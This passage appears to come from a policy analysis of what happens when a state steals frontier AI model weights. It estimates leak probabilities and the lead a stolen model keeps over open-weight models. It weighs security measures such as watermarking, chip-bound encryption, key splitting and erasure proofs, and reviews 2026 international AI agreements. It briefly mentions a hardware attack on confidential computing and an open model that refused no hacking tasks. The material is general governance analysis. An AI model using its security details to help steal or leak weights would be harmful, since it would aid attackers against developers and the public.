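| H: state holds stolen weights | 30% | 10–90% | 1 in 8,900 to 1 in 1,000 |
| T: turmoil or a disaffected insider | 10% | 3–30% | 1 in 9,900 to 1 in 1,000 |
| R: somebody removes a copy | 28% | 10–60% | 1 in 8,300 to 1 in 1,400 |
| U: copy reaches a capable, harmful user | 20% | 5–60% | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
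| A: model adds to what open models offer | 20% | 1–90% | 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 660 |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the factor with the widest range relative to its size matters most. Here that factor is A, which could range from close to zero for a model that escaped a year after the theft to close to one for a model far ahead of anything the public could download.

The historical record gives some support for T and R. The twelve episodes of turmoil near nuclear weapons occurred over roughly 500 country-years of nuclear possession, or about 2 percent a year, so the rest of the 10 percent assumed for T has to come from insiders. Together, T and R imply a 2.8 percent chance each year that the state loses a copy. In the 2010s, two US agencies lost hacking tools. If about five governments had comparable services, that makes two known losses in 50 country-years, or 4 percent a year,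 and there may have been others that nobody announced. The 2.8 percent figure is therefore not obviously too high.

The states best placed to steal frontier weights may be less prone to coups than Pakistan, so insiders may make up an even larger part of T in those states.

The result also depends on the type of harm. Groups that want to kill thousands of strangers are much rarer than ransomware gangs. If U were 0.5 percent for mass killing, the yearly chance would fall to about 1 in 120,000, but the harm could be thousands of times greater than that of an ordinary cyberattack.

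### How quickly a stolen model loses its lead

The value of A depends mainly on time. Suppose open-weight models trail the stolen model by *L* months, and a copy escapes *D* months after the theft. The copy's remaining lead is then about *L* − *D* months if the theft takes place when the developer releases the model. A later theft leaves a shorter lead.

The table uses a gap of three months for general capability, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For cybersecurity, it uses six and a half months, the midpoint of the range reported in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026).

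| Time from theft to escape | General lead left | Cybersecurity lead left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 5.5 months |
| 3 months | None | 3.5 months |
| 6 months | None | 0.5 months |
| 12 months | None | None |

Any delay between the escape and the first attack uses up more of the lead. If someone kept a copied model unused for as long as Schulte's files took to become public, even the cybersecurity lead would be gone.

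Two to six months is a safer estimate than exactly three for how long stolen weights would stay ahead of open-weight models. Raschka found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. But Kimi's weights had come out on 4 November, when the gap was only 64 days, so someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its first day would have had a lead of about two months. The other flagship open models that Raschka lists were between 71 and 175 days behind at their release. No open-weight model had yet matched the newer Claude Fable 5.2, so nobody knew how long its lead would last.

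Other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for January to May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model for public tests, knowingly or not, so the figure from private tests may be closer to the truth. If it is, a model that escaped three months after the theft would still be about half a year ahead of open models.

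The cybersecurity gap between open-weight and closed models has been shrinking, or at least is no longer growing. AISI estimated it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the open-weight Kimi had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi's weights from November. If a state had stolen Mythos 5 in June, a leak within about five months would have given hackers capabilities they could not get from a model they could download.

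Stolen uranium stays useful for much longer than stolen model weights. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so material stolen in 1992 is as useful to a bomb-maker today as it was then. Highly enriched uranium is also never released to the public, as some model weights are. A custodian therefore has to protect uranium for as long as it exists, but a released model mainly needs protection for a few months.

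This makes a single theft much less likely to coincide with turmoil. If turmoil occurs at 2 percent a year, the chance that it begins within three months of a theft is about 0.5 percent, and within six and a half months about 1.1 percent. But a government with lasting access to a developer's network could steal each new model as it appeared, and ageing would then protect the public much less. If it stole one every six months, its newest copy would be three months old on average when turmoil came.

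A model also remains dangerous after its lead runs out, because *L* − *D* measures only what the leak adds to the danger from open-weight models. If those models can already help someone attack a hospital, a leaked model of equal ability adds little to the danger, but the hospital is still at risk.

### When the lead could last longer

An unreleased model is the most worrying exception, because its lead begins before its release. If a thief takes a model *K* months before release, the remaining lead becomes *L* + *K* − *D*. If *L* is three months, a model stolen six months before release and leaked three months after the theft would still have a six-month lead. Raschka warns that the developers may have reached the scores on his chart earlier with private models, which would make the real gap longer than the published one.

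Some models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, may never be released. Banerjee thinks such models are most worth stealing, especially if they speed up AI research, because a country that was behind could use one to catch up. If one leaked, defenders would also have had no chance to use it first to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

An end to open-weight releases would have a larger effect. *L* would then keep growing, and a leaked model could stay ahead for years of anything available to the public. The companies that publish the strongest open models spend a great deal on training them and could stop giving them away. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

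Governments could also restrict open-weight models. International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes the American debate. A ban in one country would not stop publication elsewhere or remove existing copies. It would matter more if the Chinese government kept its companies' best models secret. Blocking distillation could also lengthen the lead of closed models if open-weight developers depend on it to keep up, though Just Security notes that outsiders cannot easily measure how much it helps them. Both changes would make stealing weights more attractive and a leak more harmful.

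A stolen model's lack of safeguards adds little danger once an open model matches its ability, because users can remove an open model's safeguards and some open models hardly refuse in the first place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which the open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was set. The same test put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models in both areas. Until an open model catches up, missing safeguards make a leak more dangerous, since the leaked copy would be the only unguarded model of its ability that criminals could get.

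## Whether states could cooperate to secure stolen weights

No publicly known programme or agreement secures AI weights held by another state, whether that state stole them or trained the model itself. The closest was an American export rule of January 2025, which would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, just before companies had to comply. The rule would have covered only weights that companies chose to move, not copies that a foreign government had taken.

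Most research on weight security is about preventing theft. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways to get American developers to protect their systems better. They expect government-enforced standards to give the most security, because a regulator could inspect developers and suspend the operations of any that failed to meet them. Nobody could do that to a foreign government, so an arrangement between states would depend on consent. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts identified and ranked what the field should work on. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important item. None of the top ten items deals with a copy that a state has already stolen.

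### Nunn-Lugar's tools applied to weights

Nunn-Lugar worked mostly on things that Russia could lock up, ship or cut apart. Each of its tools has some counterpart for weights.

| Tool | Counterpart for weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidating | Keep one copy on central servers and let other agencies send it questions | Someone may keep an undeclared copy |
| Counting | Register every copy and mark each one differently | An unregistered copy leaves no gap in the records |
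| Guarding | Isolated network, two-person access, slow outside connection | Insiders can collude |
| Locking | Encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can read them | Does nothing about unencrypted copies |
| Employing staff | Pay engineers if the state collapses | Does not address grievances |
| Buying back | Pay the holder to give up the weights | The seller can keep a copy |
| Destroying | Delete the files in front of inspectors | Nobody can show that no copy remains |

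The state holding the weights could take most of the useful security measures alone. It could move its copies from many sites to one, which would greatly reduce the risk of a leak and require no foreign money. It could also cheaply mark each agency's copy by slightly changing a few of the model's billions of numbers, without affecting how well it works. If a copy later turned up on the internet, the changes would identify the office that lost it, unless somebody had retrained or compressed the model enough to blur them. Employees who knew this might be less likely to leak a copy.

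Russia needed foreign help in 1992 because it could not afford doors and alarms. A government that can steal and run a frontier model would not need help paying for them. It might want advice, but RAND has already published the protections it recommends at each security level.

Paying staff would also matter less. The grants of the 1990s went to scientists whose salaries had collapsed, while Joshua Schulte had a steady government job when he took the CIA's hacking tools. Pay would become important only if the state fell apart.

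Of the tools used to secure weapons, buying them back transfers worst to stolen weights. Victims of computer crime have already tried paying thieves to delete stolen data. When police from Britain and other countries took over the servers of the ransomware gang LockBit in February 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had paid. PowerSchool, an American company that makes software for schools, paid hackers who had stolen pupils' records in December 2024 and received a video that supposedly showed the deletion. In May 2025 somebody used the same data to extort individual school districts. A government has more of a reputation to protect than a gang does, but it has no better way to prove that it kept no copy. Payment would also reward the theft, which was not a problem when America bought Russian uranium, because Russia had made the uranium itself.

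### Locking weights to particular chips

The nearest thing to a permissive action link for weights is *confidential computing*, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip. The owner stores only an encrypted copy of the weights. The maker of each approved chip builds a secret key into it. When the chip starts up, it computes a hash of the software it will run and signs the hash with that key. A separate server checks the signed hash against a list of approved chips and programs, and sends the key that decrypts the weights only if they match. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory, which even the machine's administrators should be unable to read. Anyone who copied the stored file would be unable to read it without the decryption key.

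A government could also divide the decryption key among several officials, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a secret straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each official receives one other point on the line. Any two officials can combine their points to find the line and the key. One point alone reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. More complicated curves can require any three of five officials, or any other number. A faction that controlled one ministry would then be unable to decrypt a stored copy. The choice of key holders would matter as much as the mathematics, because officials can collude. In August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev needed only three colluding officials to get control of the Soviet launch consoles.

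Parts of this are on the market. Nvidia has sold AI chips with confidential computing for several years. This feature is meant mainly to protect customers from a dishonest cloud provider or a hacker, and is much weaker against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025 American university researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to monitor the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. It let them extract signing keys and make an AI job appear to have Nvidia's protection when it did not. Chipmakers say their products are not designed to resist attackers with physical access, which a state has to every chip in its own data centres.

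Gekker and colleagues rank confidential computing for weights and other key components fourth in importance. They rank a tamper-proof "secure weight module" eighth. This is specialised hardware to protect weights from theft or misuse, which the field has yet to design and build. Existing technology could therefore already make theft by an insider harder, but it could not yet secure weights against the people who own the building.

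Encryption has to be in place before the theft. If a developer encrypted its weights properly, a thief might get only a useless file. Once a state has a readable copy, encrypting it protects only that copy, and the state still has to find and delete every other one.

If a rival offered to supply the locks, a state would also be suspicious, as Pakistan was of American codes for its warheads. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. A government that worries about back doors in an ordinary commercial chip would more likely build its own lock and keep the keys than let Washington decide which of its chips could run its best model.

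### Why inspectors could not confirm deletion

Under the START treaty, Russia and the United States eliminated a missile silo by blowing it up or digging it out, then left the hole open for 90 days so that satellites could photograph it. This was convincing because each side already had a good count of the other's silos and could see how long it took to build a new one. Destroying one silo therefore reduced the total by one. A state that deletes one copy of a model, however, loses nothing if it has another.

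Computer scientists can prove the narrower claim that a particular device has wiped its memory. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik (2010) showed how to do this for small devices in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then asks for an answer it can compute only if it has kept all the data. If the answer is right, the device had no room left for its old contents. In principle, inspectors could do the same with every drive in a data centre, provided they knew each drive's true capacity. But they could not use the method to check a drive that the host never showed them.

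A clean inspection would add little reassurance. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a state which promises to delete a model keeps a hidden copy, and that inspectors would find such a copy one time in ten. If they find nothing, the chance that a copy exists is still (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5), or 47 percent. Inspectors who would find a hidden copy nine times in ten could bring it down to 9 percent, but it is hard to see how they could be that reliable when the copy may be on a pocket-sized drive. Official assurances can be unreliable too. The head of South Africa's Project Coast reported that its papers had been destroyed when trunks of them remained.

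The two sides would also have to agree on what to delete. By the time inspectors arrived, the holder might have retrained the model for military work or used its outputs to train another. The retrained version would still contain most of the original, and the new model might have many of the original's abilities without containing any of its weights.

Inspectors would do better to monitor how the holder uses the weights. Large data centres are hard to hide, so a state could agree to let others check what its biggest ones were running. These checks might limit the state's own use of a stolen model, but they would do much less about leakage, because a gang would need only a couple of servers to run it.

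The one advantage an agreement would have is that a released model loses its lead within months, after which a hidden copy matters less. But governments could not negotiate an agreement in that time. The main American upgrades at Russian warhead stores were not finished until 2009. To secure a stolen model while it was still ahead, governments would have to agree on the arrangements before they knew which model would be stolen.

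### Admitting the theft

A state that asked for help securing stolen weights would have to admit stealing them. It would face sanctions or retaliation, and the developer might sue any company that used the model. The state can avoid these consequences by keeping quiet, as long as nobody discovers the theft.

The victim's government could object that it would be spending money to guard what a rival had stolen from one of its companies, and that other states might conclude that theft brings technical assistance. The rival could also reasonably ask why it should protect its copy better than the United States requires the developer to protect the original. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the AI executives President Donald Trump convened in September signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation. Mitch and colleagues rate self-regulation,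 even with voluntary government help, as the weakest of their four approaches for security.

Inspections would expose secrets on both sides. Foreign inspectors in the holder's data centres could learn about its networks and its other models. To show that a file came from its model, the developer might have to reveal how it marks its weights, which would show future thieves which marks to remove.

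Washington paid to help guard the Soviet arsenal, but this is a weaker precedent for cooperation than it seems. Moscow owned its warheads openly and had declared many of its missiles under treaties, so it could accept help without confessing to anything. It also desperately needed money. Russia lost interest in the help once it recovered, and China today is much richer than Russia was even then.

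Pakistan is a better precedent, because the United States helped it guard nuclear weapons built partly with centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan had stolen, and did not make it account for the designs first. So a government can help secure the product of a theft if it is frightened enough of who might get it next. But the designs were not stolen from the United States, and Pakistan was its ally at the time.

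### A shared interest in keeping weights from terrorists

The best-known argument for cooperation between rivals is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They compare advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which rival powers agreed to keep from spreading even while they competed. Any major power could suffer from an AI-assisted pandemic or an attack on its electricity grid. They therefore want states to track advanced chips, protect model weights and build safeguards into the models to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists.

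Another part of the same strategy makes cooperation harder. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to deter each other from racing to dominance by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects, if necessary by hacking them or attacking their data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that plans to hack a rival's AI projects has little reason to help secure them.

RAND's security levels suggest a compromise. If the United States helped a rival reach level 3, terrorists would find the weights harder to steal, but American intelligence could still get in. The rival would realize this too, and might want to strengthen its security further on its own. A leak is also at least as likely to start with the holder's own staff as with outside hackers.

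Critics have attacked both ideas. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states could not see a rival's progress clearly enough, or rely on sabotage to stop it. If they are right, keeping sabotage possible is a poor reason to leave a rival's weights badly protected. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, criticised nonproliferation in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argued that once one developer reaches a new capability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly, so keeping it from others would require ever more intrusive controls. She would use the time before it spreads to strengthen society's defences.

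Her objection is a good one against trying to contain a capability forever, but it is weaker against guarding a stolen copy for a few months, because defenders would use that time to prepare. If the developer never releases the model, the copy could be worth guarding for considerably longer.

States could start by cooperating on something less sensitive than model weights. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered whether joint research would strengthen a rival or expose secrets. They found that verification methods and shared protocols were among the more suitable subjects. American and Chinese engineers could, for example, work together on a way to check what a data centre is running, and they would not need to inspect a real one while developing it.

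### What governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI at three summits during the year. The May talks in Beijing ended with nothing signed, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September the two governments held what *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls their first AI dialogue. Xi Jinping then visited Washington. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) covers the Chinese account of the visit, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

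The September visit produced two commitments, which the US and China described in nearly identical statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another session due by November, and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Two months later, they still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

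On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the speech and adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

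After the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He also said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the military understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a wider agreement, but "minimum guardrails" is too vague to bind anyone. These accounts describe no obligation on either country to protect weights, whether its own or anybody else's.

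The Paris Call of 9 November is more detailed, but neither country signed it. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, though some press reports counted six countries and ten companies. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results. Developers also promise to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", which would exclude a stolen copy. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

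The wording on incidents is softer. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing information about serious cyber incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Such incidents would presumably include the theft of a model, but the declaration does not mention the theft or custody of weights. The French group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

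At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that AI targeting and other military uses were within reach of non-state armed groups (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His appeal is not binding, but governments could choose to include rules on weights in the kind of framework he wants.

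The US-Chinese incident channel is the most useful of these for a leak, and the two countries could add promises to it modelled on a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each side promised to keep improving its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, and to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might lead to a detonation. Neither had to accept inspectors. A similar promise about frontier models could cover every model a government holds, so the government could sign without disclosing where any of them came from. Warning the other country of a leak would be harder, because the model's developer might recognise it from the description.
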